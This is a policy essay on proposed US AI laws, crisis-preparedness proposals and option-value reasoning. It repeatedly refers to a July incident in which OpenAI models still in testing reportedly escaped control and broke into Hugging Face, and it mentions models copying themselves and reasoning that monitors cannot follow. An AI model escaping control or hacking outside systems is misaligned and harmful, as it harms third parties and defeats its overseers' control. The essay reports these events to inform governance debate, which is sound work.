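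The sponsors turned the oversight part of this draft into a bill in seven weeks. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay from the Canary Institute, describes the changes. Companies would have to report an incident within 72 hours instead of 15 days, and those with little revenue would no longer be exempt from the basic duties. The bill also added a power to suspend a model. The drafters had probably settled on this power before they knew whose models had escaped, because the sponsors' official summary already describes it and has a file name dated 21 July, the day OpenAI took responsibility. The incident gave the drafters a strong argument for the bill but probably influenced little of its text.

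Hawley and Blumenthal also had a bill ready. U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), from September of that year, would have set up a federal testing programme "to provide Congress with the empirical data" it needed for oversight. According to MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, the Department of Energy would then have had 360 days to recommend a permanent system, which could include licensing, a new agency or "adaptive governance". If Congress had passed the bill by the end of 2025, that recommendation would have been due by December 2026, when Congress could have used it.

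The MONITOR and SAFE texts came out after the break-in, but many of their ideas are older. Schiff's bill would require a licence to release an advanced model, an idea Hawley and Blumenthal proposed in 2023. The SAFE AI Act includes safety frameworks and incident reports, as SB 53 does. It would also put government evaluators inside AI companies. Two months before the bill came out, Anthropic's chief executive had promised to give outside evaluators desks at the company.

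Other parts of the SAFE draft go further than anything in the June text. The draft would hold developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions, and would give CAISI power over the pace of development. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) quotes Jacobs complaining that companies write their own rules while their models hack other companies. In her case, the incident seems to have influenced both the bill's content and the argument for it.

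### How the bills would keep up with AI

The table compares the July version of the FRONTIER Act with the three proposals as *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) described them on 4 December.

| | FRONTIER, July | FRONTIER, revised | MONITOR | SAFE draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal standards | Minimum requirements for companies' safety frameworks | No binding safety standards | Approval before release | Binding safety standards |
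| Who checks models or companies | Licensed private verifiers | Private verifiers | Private verifiers | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Power to stop a model | Temporary orders against imminent catastrophic risk | Government can block dangerous models | Government can refuse approval | Commerce Secretary can block release |
| State laws | States can't add duties in three areas | Stronger laws survive | Stronger laws survive | Stronger laws survive |

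All of the proposals would put a regulator in the Commerce Department. The July text, U.S. Congress' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would give most of the work to a new Under Secretary for AI Security, who would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks and would have to review them at least once a year. Bullock thinks the power to set and update such requirements is the main advantage of a federal law. Under California's SB 53, xAI, the developer of Grok, could comply by publishing a framework that describes its practices in cursory terms, and no state official can demand a better one. A federal regulator could set a minimum standard and raise it as the best companies improved.

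The bill also tries to keep the private verifiers up to date. A licence applicant must explain how its methods will keep pace with changes in AI, and the Under Secretary must revoke the licence if new technology makes those methods obsolete. The provision is clever because a verifier that stopped improving would lose its business. However, it relies on the Under Secretary having staff who can tell when a method no longer works.

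The rule for changing the bill's coverage is much worse. The bill defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, as California's law does. The Under Secretary must review this threshold at least every two years, taking better algorithms into account, but can only raise it. As training becomes more efficient, the Under Secretary could find that a model below the threshold is dangerous but have no power to regulate it under the bill. The Canary Institute suggests in its essay that the Under Secretary be allowed to lower the threshold.

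Every order issued under the emergency power would have a sunset clause. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the Commerce Secretary could renew it only by making a fresh finding of imminent catastrophic risk. No other federal official could restrict a model on those grounds. Private verifiers would have to alert the Secretary to such a risk within 72 hours, but only about five companies, those with over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire a verifier.

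Smaller developers would still have to report incidents. The bill counts any loss of control of a model as an incident, even if no one is hurt, so it would probably cover another escape like July's, while SB 53 might not.

All these duties would need people and money. The June draft authorised $100 million a year for CAISI and let it pay technical experts above normal government rates. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that the July bill creates the Under Secretary in one line of its definitions, with no budget. The essay also found broken cross-references in the bill, a sign that the sponsors had cut it quickly from the longer draft.

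The SAFE draft deals most directly with the speed of AI. It would let CAISI require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the resources they put into developing them. CAISI could also require a set level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The Commerce Secretary could order companies to halt almost as soon as the law passed, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. At METR's estimated rate, AI time horizons would grow about 18-fold in that time. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would require large developers to publish their frameworks within a year. At the same rate, time horizons would grow about sevenfold in that year.

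If state laws survive, states can fill some of the gap while a federal regulator gets ready. California could pass SB 27, for example, and start adjusting its limits on AI research long before most of the SAFE AI Act applied. Companies would then have to follow several sets of rules, which is what Obernolte wanted to prevent.

### Did a policy window open?

In Kingdon's theory, a proposal passes when there is a pressing problem, a ready policy and favourable politics at the same time. By the end of July, Congress had the problem and several policies. In September, McDaniel (2026) found in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* that legislators were more willing to regulate AI, but that quick progress was not certain.

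It is too early to count this as evidence against the theory. The Oil Pollution Act came 17 months after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, and the cyber reporting law came 10 months after the Colonial Pipeline attack. The 2008 bank rescue and the Patriot Act came much faster, but both followed events that frightened most of the country. The break-in at Hugging Face alarmed people who follow AI, but it was a fairly weak focusing event because it killed nobody and, unlike the pipeline attack, caused no fuel shortages. The theory is also hard to test while events are unfolding, because its supporters can always say that political conditions weren't right yet.

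The politics did change in some ways. OpenAI endorsed bills it had not previously endorsed, and by December none of the three main proposals would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

The incident may also have made the prepared bill look too weak, since a policy prepared for one level of public concern may not suit a higher one. On 16 September a coalition including Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the Future of Life Institute sent the Senate a letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The coalition's "minimum threshold" was binding government standards, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. The July version of the FRONTIER Act meets only part of that. Advocates who might have welcomed the bill in June had a reason to hold out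 for more in September, and the stronger proposals then needed new text and new sponsors.

People who want regulation disagree about whether Congress should pass a weak bill first. Lehane thinks the greater risk is waiting too long. Hashim argued in October that a law like Anthropic's could "slam" the window shut on stronger rules. Bullock thinks even a badly run federal system would be useful, because it would build expertise and give a later administration legal powers. But he opposed the June draft as written because it would have overridden so many state laws. Whether a weak bill is worth passing depends largely on how easily officials could strengthen it later. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, they could tighten the requirements for safety frameworks every year but could never extend the law to models with less compute.

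### Why Congress hadn't passed a law

The election calendar explains part of the delay. Members spend most of August and October of an election year at home, campaigning. Bills that haven't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Since the November election, Democrats have also had a reason to wait for their incoming majority. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, expected AI proposals to get a more serious hearing if Democrats won at least one chamber. But Democrats will still need President Trump's signature, or two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto.

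The dispute over state laws has hurt a bill's chances more, because it divides the members of Congress whose votes it needs. In 2025 Obernolte supported a moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. His June draft with Trahan would have overridden, for three years, any state law "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. The draft drew opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

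The July version's clause on state laws covered only transparency on catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. Rep. Lori Trahan's office announced that this change had won over the consumer group Public Knowledge, though the narrower clause had no end date. Trahan's later revision lets stronger state laws stand, but Obernolte hasn't formally joined it. Each concession on state laws has brought in groups on one side and made the bill less attractive to Republicans who wanted one national rule. Trahan and Obernolte are still talking, and without some agreement of this kind, a bill has little chance of getting through a divided government.

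Fear of falling behind China came up repeatedly at the September hearing. Joni Ernst, a Republican, said that China wouldn't pause if the United States did, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, said policymakers were caught "between a rock and a hard place". Ruben Gallego, also a Democrat, doubted that China, which censors the internet so heavily, would let AI agents run out of control. This concern is a serious obstacle to Sanders's proposed pause and to the SAFE draft's limits on growth. But it doesn't explain the fate of the FRONTIER Act well, because the act mostly requires reports and audits and would stop a model only if catastrophe looked imminent.

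The effect of company lobbying is harder to measure. OpenAI publicly asked for a law, and Anthropic wrote one, but companies can favour regulation in general and still push for a weak version, as critics accuse Anthropic of doing. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that started in 2025 with more than $100 million and opposes many state AI laws. No public evidence shows that a company blocked a particular vote. Lobbying has probably influenced the bills' content more than whether Congress votes on them.

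The White House has also made a law seem less urgent by acting on its own. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from public use. Bullock criticises this as a scramble under legal powers not designed for AI. A White House body called the SI Force has since told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. This order works faster than any of the bills would, but a president can quickly drop it.

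The calendar and the dispute over state laws caused most of the delay. Neither is a reason to think the bills will fail in 2027.

### The dispute over missing standards

Joshua Achiam, who has worked on safety at OpenAI, blamed the safety movement, saying its advocates had not produced standards that governments could simply adopt. One reply pointed to Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a 2024 article that defends compute thresholds as the best tool for keeping the burden of regulation down. Governments did adopt compute thresholds, which are used in President Biden's executive order, the EU's AI Act, SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act. But a threshold only determines which models a law covers, not whether a model is safe enough to release.

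Advocates can give better examples. SB 53 provided text that Congress copied, and independent experts helped write the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Achiam is wrong if he means that governments had no usable drafts.

He has a much stronger case on technical tests. The FRONTIER Act requires verifiers to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, without explaining how to measure either. OpenAI's own blueprint for federal rules is also incomplete. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), one of its requirements would be effective only once CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every new frontier model, and its rule on liability for severe harms is a principle that still needs to be turned into a workable standard. Lorica raises a similar problem with proposals to pause recursive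 self-improvement, asking whether a pause would apply to a company whose coding agent improves its training software, or only to one whose agent also runs the experiments and picks the best results.

It seems unfair to blame advocates for all of this, because some of the missing standards depend on science that nobody has done. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing organisation Apollo Research, told senators that some models already reason in language people can't fully follow, and that researchers have no reliable way to monitor this reasoning. The companies also have the best access to the models, so they are better placed than advocates to develop tests.

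Supporters of private verifiers see the lack of tests as a reason to license such verifiers. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argues that the government shouldn't just fund CAISI to run the tests, because the science has to be developed quickly. In an endorsement published by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a group that promotes private verifiers, likewise prefers competing verifiers to fixed rules set by Congress. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that there are only about five frontier companies, so a government team might test them faster and more independently than private verifiers, which is the approach the SAFE draft takes.

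All three proposals leave the technical details to a regulator or to verifiers, so missing standards don't explain why Congress hasn't voted. The lack of standards could cause serious trouble after a law passes, though. European standards bodies took 41 months to publish their first standard for the AI Act. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, an office that doesn't exist yet and has no budget would have 180 days to write its rules.

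## Proposals for preparing AI policy before it is needed

A new regulator can write good rules in 180 days only if it starts with people who understand the technology. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) propose that governments hire those people now, before anyone has settled what the rules should be. Others want governments to draft treaties and emergency powers in advance, or to rehearse the first days of an AI crisis. Preparation usually costs less than strict regulation, but it helps only if a government gets a warning in time and acts on it.

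### Building the capacity to regulate

Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, think governments should avoid strict AI rules in the short term while building up the ability to write and enforce them. They call this "radical optionality". Optionality means keeping choices open, and the radical part is the spending: they would have governments put "an almost unlimited amount" of money, effort and political capital into it. They make four assumptions:

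1. Within ten years, AI might change society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
2. Nobody knows what such AI will be able to do, what its risks and benefits will be, or how best to govern it.
3. It would have major military uses as well as civilian ones, so governments will have to oversee it somehow.
4. Building the institutions to do that takes years.

A draft by Winter and Bullock included a fifth assumption, that AI's benefits will probably outweigh its risks. Dropping it was sensible, because a government that expects AI to go badly needs competent officials at least as much as an optimistic one does.

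| Area | What Winter and Bullock propose |
|---|---|
| Reporting | Developers send sensitive safety information to a federal agency and publish the rest |
| Whistleblowers | Staff can report serious dangers without retaliation, even if nobody has broken a law |
| Information sharing | Companies can share safety findings without breaching antitrust law, and allied governments share test results |
| Definitions | An agency, not the legislature, defines "frontier model" and updates the definition |
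| Testing | Congress gives its AI testing body, CAISI, a legal basis, more money and a wider role |
| Security | The government writes voluntary standards for protecting model weights and may require them in its contracts |
| Hiring | Agencies pay more, hire faster and keep a reserve of outside experts for emergencies |
| State laws | Congress doesn't override them until it has decided what should replace them |

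Most of these measures would place little burden on companies. The Biden administration proposed a reporting rule that, by Winter and Bullock's estimate, would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. OpenAI and Anthropic suggested changes to the details but didn't object to the basic idea. The government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. Better protection for whistleblowers would also be a small burden. California's SB 53 protects people who report catastrophic risks only if their job involves assessing or managing those risks. An engineer on another team who noticed a danger might have no protection unless the company had also broken a law.

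The argument for nearly unlimited spending is weaker. Winter and Bullock reason that even if a measure has a 95% chance of achieving nothing, the other 5% justifies the money, given how much is at stake. Almost any measure passes that test, so it doesn't help a government choose between them. Experts are also scarcer than money, and a specialist who reads companies' reports all year can't also test models. Still, the United States could spend much more before reaching this limit. In 2023, Britain committed £100 million over two years to its AI Safety Institute, and Bullock (2026) puts the institute's funding at ten times that of its American counterpart.

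A bigger gap in the proposal is that Winter and Bullock like the idea of if-then rules but don't propose a condition that would trigger one. Bullock concedes that people may not agree on when AI has become advanced enough to require regulation. A government with excellent information can still put off acting on it, as the Bureau of Industry and Security did for three years over remote access to restricted chips.

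### Treaties and emergency powers drafted in advance

Treaties are even slower. *The scramble getting in position to pace the frontier*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took three years to negotiate and two more to implement, while the Cuban Missile Crisis lasted thirteen days. The essay predicts that when a president finally takes very powerful AI seriously, the situation will look much more like the missile crisis.

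Wilkinson and colleagues, writing for Chatham House, recommend off-the-shelf treaties and set three conditions for one to work. First, governments must agree on the core in advance, including the main obligations, the wording and, in general terms, how to check compliance. Second, the rest should come in modules, so that negotiators can pick the parts that suit the crisis and amend them later. Third, countries must be ready to enforce the agreement through existing bodies, since there will be no time to create new ones. The Financial Stability Board, for example, already coordinates governments in financial crises and could do the same if AI systems caused a crash. Governments could also agree on "red lines", such as the use of AI to design biological weapons, and decide beforehand what would happen if one were crossed.

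The first condition is the hardest to meet because the United States and China disagree about the main obligations. If they could settle these in advance, they would hardly need a crisis to reach an agreement. Drafting would still narrow the dispute, as it did before the Kigali Amendment.

Wilkinson and colleagues studied three past crises to see when a shock leads to lasting cooperation. The 2008 financial crisis did so mainly because central banks and finance ministries already had the power to act. The other two cases are less encouraging.

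In May 2017 a program called WannaCry locked the files on more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and demanded ransoms. Britain's National Health Service cancelled appointments and procedures, at a cost of £92 million. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but many organisations hadn't installed it. An independent researcher stopped the spread on the evening of the attack by buying a domain name. Britain then centralised its response to cyberattacks, but very little changed internationally. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute this to the lack of an international institution with jurisdiction or a prepared procedure. An equally good explanation is that the problem was easy to fix, so governments had little reason to negotiate.

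COVID-19 was far worse, with between 19 and 36 million excess deaths, and countries still mostly acted on their own. The World Health Organization couldn't enforce anything. Governments disputed where the virus had come from, blamed one another and competed for vaccines. The Pandemic Agreement that countries later adopted still has no binding commitments on sharing vaccines fairly or paying for preparation.

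From these cases Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules if:

- the harm is obvious
- it hits all the major powers about equally
- it happens in a field where people already trust the technical experts
- institutions for coordinating a response already exist

Three cases can't establish a general rule, but the list is plausible, and it's discouraging for AI. If terrorists used an AI model to help make a virus, investigators might need years to show where the virus came from, and would then have to show that the model had made a difference. If the model was American or Chinese, the other country would have an obvious target for blame. Governments can't choose what kind of crisis they get, but they can build institutions and expert teams beforehand. Wilkinson and colleagues would start with rapid-response teams from countries that already share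 intelligence, which is realistic but would leave out China.

They also want each government to give itself dormant powers at home. Under stated trigger conditions, officials could demand data from companies, temporarily restrict an AI system's operation and call in foreign help, all subject to courts and strict transparency rules. The trigger is difficult to write. A threshold based on deaths would not cover an incident like July's break-in at Hugging Face, which killed nobody, while a phrase like "a serious AI emergency" would let the officials who want the power decide whether they can use it. An order to shut a model down is also useless unless the developer has a working way to do so, and it cannot recall copies of a model whose weights have already been published.

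### China's emergency system

China already has many of the mechanisms that Wilkinson and colleagues recommend. In February 2025 its National Emergency Response Plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Chinese law divides emergency work into four phases, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) suggests measures for each.

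| Phase | Suggested measures for AI |
|---|---|
| Prevention and preparedness | Safeguards tied to capability thresholds, and direct channels between developers and the government |
| Monitoring and early warning | Regular tests for dangerous capabilities, and a watch for suspicious requests and for models copying themselves |
| Response and rescue | Suspending access to dangerous models, fixing faults quickly and reporting incidents |
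| Recovery and reconstruction | Investigations that don't assign blame, updated safeguards and regular exercises |

Zhang and colleagues' most practical idea is to add two requirements to China's registration process for generative AI. Companies must already register public generative AI services and have them assessed for 31 risks, mostly to do with content, discrimination, fair dealing, individual rights and reliability. Under the proposal, each developer would also need a frontier safety policy, a set of if-then commitments like those of Anthropic and OpenAI, with several thresholds above the current model's abilities. Each model would also have to be tested for catastrophic risks, for example with the tests the Shanghai AI Laboratory has developed.

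Because companies already have to register, regulators could add these requirements without building a new system. The requirements would also help with broken promises. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, twenty companies promised to publish safety frameworks, but eight of them, including all three Chinese signatories, hadn't done so. A company is much more likely to produce a framework if it needs one to launch a product.

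But developers register models just before public release, and the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing. A Chinese developer could have a similar accident months before it had to register the model. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that safety policies work best against dangers that people can foresee and measure.

### Rehearsing the first days

Some AI policy advocates are planning for a moment like February 2020, when COVID-19 was spreading but most Western governments had barely reacted. Within weeks, it dominated their work. These advocates think AI could become the top political issue just as suddenly, and that officials will then have no time to think. They want every organisation in the field to keep a checklist for the one to three crises it considers most likely, and to update it about twice a year. The checklist would name who will brief which officials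 and which policy to ask for, and list what must happen in the first 72 hours, the first week and the first month.

The checklist is probably most useful for working out what has to be done in advance. If the plan for the first day is to call a committee's senior staff, somebody has to get to know them beforehand. *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, an essay on how advocates can influence crisis legislation, recommends proposals short enough to anchor a negotiation and technically sound enough to survive criticism. Congressional staff should already have seen them. Companies have a large head start, with more than 3,500 registered federal lobbyists working on AI.

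A 72-hour timetable can run out before key facts are known. Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in five days before OpenAI took responsibility for it. Anyone following such a timetable would have had to explain the incident to Congress without knowing whose models were involved or whether the attack was deliberate. Advocates have good reason to move early, because the first plausible account of a crisis tends to stick, but this also makes early mistakes hard to correct. A better plan would have separate branches for what people know on the first day and what they are still finding out.

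Governments need rehearsals more than advocates do, because they would have to carry out the response. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* argues that people working on AI rules concentrate on preventing disasters and rarely plan for what to do if prevention fails. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend exercises in which officials, companies and outside experts act out a crisis. These exercises are cheap and can expose mundane but serious problems, such as two agencies each expecting the other to call the company.

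### What a usable proposal contains

A proposal prepared in advance needs legal text, a budget, a named agency, and tests that officials can use to decide whether a company or model complies. It also needs a sponsor in government who will use their political influence to advance it.

Few AI proposals have all five. The table compares four of them.

| Proposal | Legal text | Agency | Budget | Tests | Sponsor |
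|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Winter and Bullock support | Yes | Existing agencies | Little needed | Not needed | Senator Chuck Grassley and others |
| Wilkinson and colleagues' off-the-shelf treaty | Not drafted | Existing international bodies | None given | Red lines still to agree | None named |
| Zhang and colleagues' registration rules | Described, not drafted | Existing regulators | None given | Partly available | None named |
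| Tessari L'Allié's plan for Canada | Not drafted | Federal government in general | None given | None given | None named |

The plan for Canada comes from AIGS Canada, a non-profit. In *Preparing for the AI Crisis*, Tessari L'Allié (2025) warned in October 2025 that governments might have less than 18 months to put global solutions in place. He wants Canada to host talks, present "actionable treaty proposals" and prepare its tax system for a fall in income from employment. But the paper contains no draft treaty or tax figures. It could help a minister decide what to work on, but wouldn't be much use in a crisis that had already started.

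The whistleblower bill is the most complete of the four partly because it is the least ambitious. It doesn't require anyone to decide whether a model is dangerous, so it needs no tests. Tests take the longest to develop, and a government can't rush them in a week. If money for preparation is limited, it should probably go to tests before more drafting.

### A toy example of option value

Economists use the term "option value" for the value of keeping a choice open until more information arrives. The following toy example shows how it works, using made-up numbers in arbitrary units.

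Suppose AI has a 20% chance of causing 100 units of harm. A strict rule would cost 15 units, mostly in lost benefits, and would prevent all the harm. A government that waits without preparing could still impose the rule when it sees a warning, but its clumsy response would prevent only 30% of the harm. If it spent 1 unit on preparation, its late response would prevent 80%.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected cost |
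|---|---|---|
| Strict rule now | 15 | 15 |
| Wait without preparing | 0.2 × (70 + 15) | 17 |
| Prepare, then act on a warning | 1 + 0.2 × (20 + 15) | 8 |
| Prepare, but the warning comes too late | 1 + 0.2 × (70 + 15) | 18 |

Preparing is the best choice when the warning comes in time. The government then imposes the strict rule only in the 20% of cases where it turns out to need it, which saves 7 compared with imposing the rule now. But if the warning comes too late and the response again prevents only 30% of the harm, preparing is the worst choice and acting now is the best.

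In practice nobody knows whether the warning will come in time. If *w* is the chance that it does, preparing has an expected cost of 18 − 10*w*, which is less than 15 when *w* is above 30%. With a reliable warning, preparing is better than a strict rule now as long as the chance of harm is below 40%. Above that, the government will probably need the rule anyway, so it is better to adopt it now and get its full protection.

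False alarms make preparation less attractive. If a quarter of the harmless cases also produced a warning, and the government imposed the rule each time, the expected cost would rise from 8 to 11.

A strict rule looks better if it's easy to repeal. Suppose the government could drop the rule early if AI proved safe, reducing its cost in that case to 3. The expected cost of acting now would then be 0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × 3 = 5.4, less than that of preparing. So a sunset clause or an easy route to repeal has option value too, and the argument for waiting is strongest against rules that are hard to undo.

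### Which choice is irreversible?

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out the underlying theory in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), using the example of whether to develop a piece of wild land. Preserving the land leaves open the choice to develop it later, but development can't be undone. If people expect to learn more about what the land is worth, developing it now has to offer enough extra benefit to make up for losing that choice, even for a decision-maker who doesn't mind risk.

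People disagree about which AI decisions would be hard to reverse. Winter and Bullock worry about regulation, because rules tend to be "much stickier" than people expect and a country may be unable to change course. Supporters of early restrictions worry that the effects of the technology will be hard to undo. Both can be right about different decisions. Publishing the weights of a dangerous model becomes irreversible within days, while legislators can repeal a licensing law, though they rarely do. Arrow and Fisher's argument therefore supports caution about a few specific steps, such as publishing weights, much more clearly than it supports regulating everything or nothing.

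Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply similar reasoning to how fast an economy should adopt a technology like AI. In their model, each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to be disastrous, and if it does, some sectors that have adopted it won't be able to switch back. A sector should switch only when:

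yearly gain > *μ* × *λ* × *η* × lifetime loss

Here *μ* is the current probability that the technology will prove disastrous, and *λ* is the yearly rate at which the disaster would arrive in that case. *η* is the chance that the sector gets stuck with the technology, and the lifetime loss is how much the sector would then lose. With *μ* at 20%, *λ* at 10% a year and *η* at 50%, their product is 1%, so a sector should adopt the technology if its yearly gain from doing so exceeds 1% of the lifetime loss. Each year without a disaster lowers *μ* slightly. After ten such years, *μ* falls to about 8% and the required gain to roughly 0.4% of the lifetime loss. Society should therefore adopt the technology gradually, starting with the sectors where it could do the least damage.

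They also found, surprisingly, that a faster-improving technology generally calls for slower adoption if a disaster would do great damage. A more capable technology does more harm when it goes wrong, and when most of the benefits lie far in the future, a short delay loses only a small part of them.

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about a technology's dangers just as time passes. If people learn mainly by using the technology, they learn less by waiting, and small supervised trials like Utah's become more valuable. Acemoglu and Lensman advise interpreting their results with caution. But based on their model, they suggest that a government that can't set a separate tax for each sector should bar the technology from the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough. Radical optionality mostly leaves such restrictions for later.

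### Will there be a clear warning?

Anton Leicht, in *Against Wake-Up Calls*, thinks that *w* in the toy example is low. He gives several reasons why AI might do great harm without first producing an event that changes politics.

Good safeguards could stop small-time criminals but not a determined group with money and skill, so the first serious misuse of AI might already be a catastrophe. Near misses rarely make national headlines. Job losses could build up slowly, with slightly fewer vacancies each year and no month that looks like a crisis. People may also fail to notice AI's part in an event. After a large cyberattack causes power cuts, Congress may pass a law on power grid security and move on well before investigators find out how the hackers worked.

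Leicht also worries that a warning could draw attention to the wrong risk. If a deepfake caused a market panic, for example, it could lead to a law on deepfakes, and legislators might then think they had dealt with AI. He compares this to the Maginot Line, the fortifications France built after an earlier alarm about Germany, which the German army went around in 1940.

The events of July 2026 are mixed evidence. An accident that killed nobody did get national attention, and the public learned of AI's role within days. But the public learned so quickly because OpenAI came forward, which a criminal gang wouldn't do. Congress still hadn't passed a law by early December.

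His argument is a good reason not to make a whole strategy depend on a crisis, but a government can partly address it by improving its chances of a warning. Incident reports, protected whistleblowers and investigators who can spot AI's role in an attack would all raise *w*. In the toy example, if *w* is 40%, preparing costs 14. If spending another 2 on detection raised *w* to 80%, the total would fall to 12. Leicht recommends investing in the ability to trace harms to AI. He also wants AI safety groups to ally with unions and others whose issue might be the one that reaches the headlines.

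### Stale drafts and abuse of power

A prepared text can be out of date by the time anyone needs it. The 2024 version of California's SB 1047 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, DeepSeek produced R1 from a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock also cite the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which Congress passed to deal with home taping shortly before personal computers made most of it irrelevant.

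Drafters can reduce this problem by writing in modules and letting an agency set the numbers, but somebody still has to maintain the text. Even when a warning comes in time, the draft may be out of date. If warnings come in time in 60% of cases, and the draft still fits the technology in half of those, preparation works only 30% of the time. In the toy example, that makes it no better than adopting a strict rule now. Even a carefully written draft may therefore be worth very little if nobody has updated it for three years.

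Abuse of power is a more serious objection, and it is why Winter and Bullock left wider emergency powers out of their proposals. They point to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, in which the government appeared to use powers meant for foreign adversaries to punish an American company over a contract negotiation. In August 2026 a federal court in California found one of the government's actions to be unconstitutional retaliation, but in September an appeals court upheld a similar action under a different law, so a company can't rely on judges to stop every misuse.

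The usual safeguards are a narrow trigger, written reasons, court review and a short sunset clause. Winter and Bullock also propose letting officials use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders. None of these would stop a determined president for long, so the size of the power matters too. Preparing saved 7 units in the toy example, but a dormant power with a 10% chance of causing 80 units of harm through misuse would add an expected harm of 8, which is more than the saving. An agency that is good at testing models is much harder to turn against the public than one that can shut companies down, so governments should build testing capacity freely but grant shutdown powers sparingly.

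### Does preparing replace acting?

Politicians who don't want to regulate can fund a testing institute, announce that they are preparing, and do nothing more, which may be convenient for companies. This worry is reasonable, and Wilkinson and colleagues call their own approach "explicitly second-best" to agreeing on rules before a crisis.

Winter and Bullock reply that people who want stricter rules should still support these measures, because the measures can pass now and don't stop anyone from campaigning for more. They don't legally prevent stricter rules, but they do take up people's time, since a congressional office that spends a year on a reporting bill has less time for a licensing bill. Much of their list is also regulation already, because a company that has to report its test results and submit to audits is under light but binding rules.

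Governments can also pass some rules now while preparing others. Suppose a modest rule cost 3 and halved the chance of harm to 10%. The expected cost of the rule and preparation together would be 3 + 1 + 0.1 × 35 = 7.5, slightly less than that of preparing alone, so a rule like this is worth passing without waiting for a warning.

The main disagreement is over strict measures, such as a licensing system that blocks most new models or a long pause in development. People who think the chance of catastrophe is well above the toy example's 40%, or that no warning will come in time, consider even excellent preparation inadequate. Bullock accepts that someone confident that the benefits of strict rules outweigh the harms can reasonably want more than he proposes.
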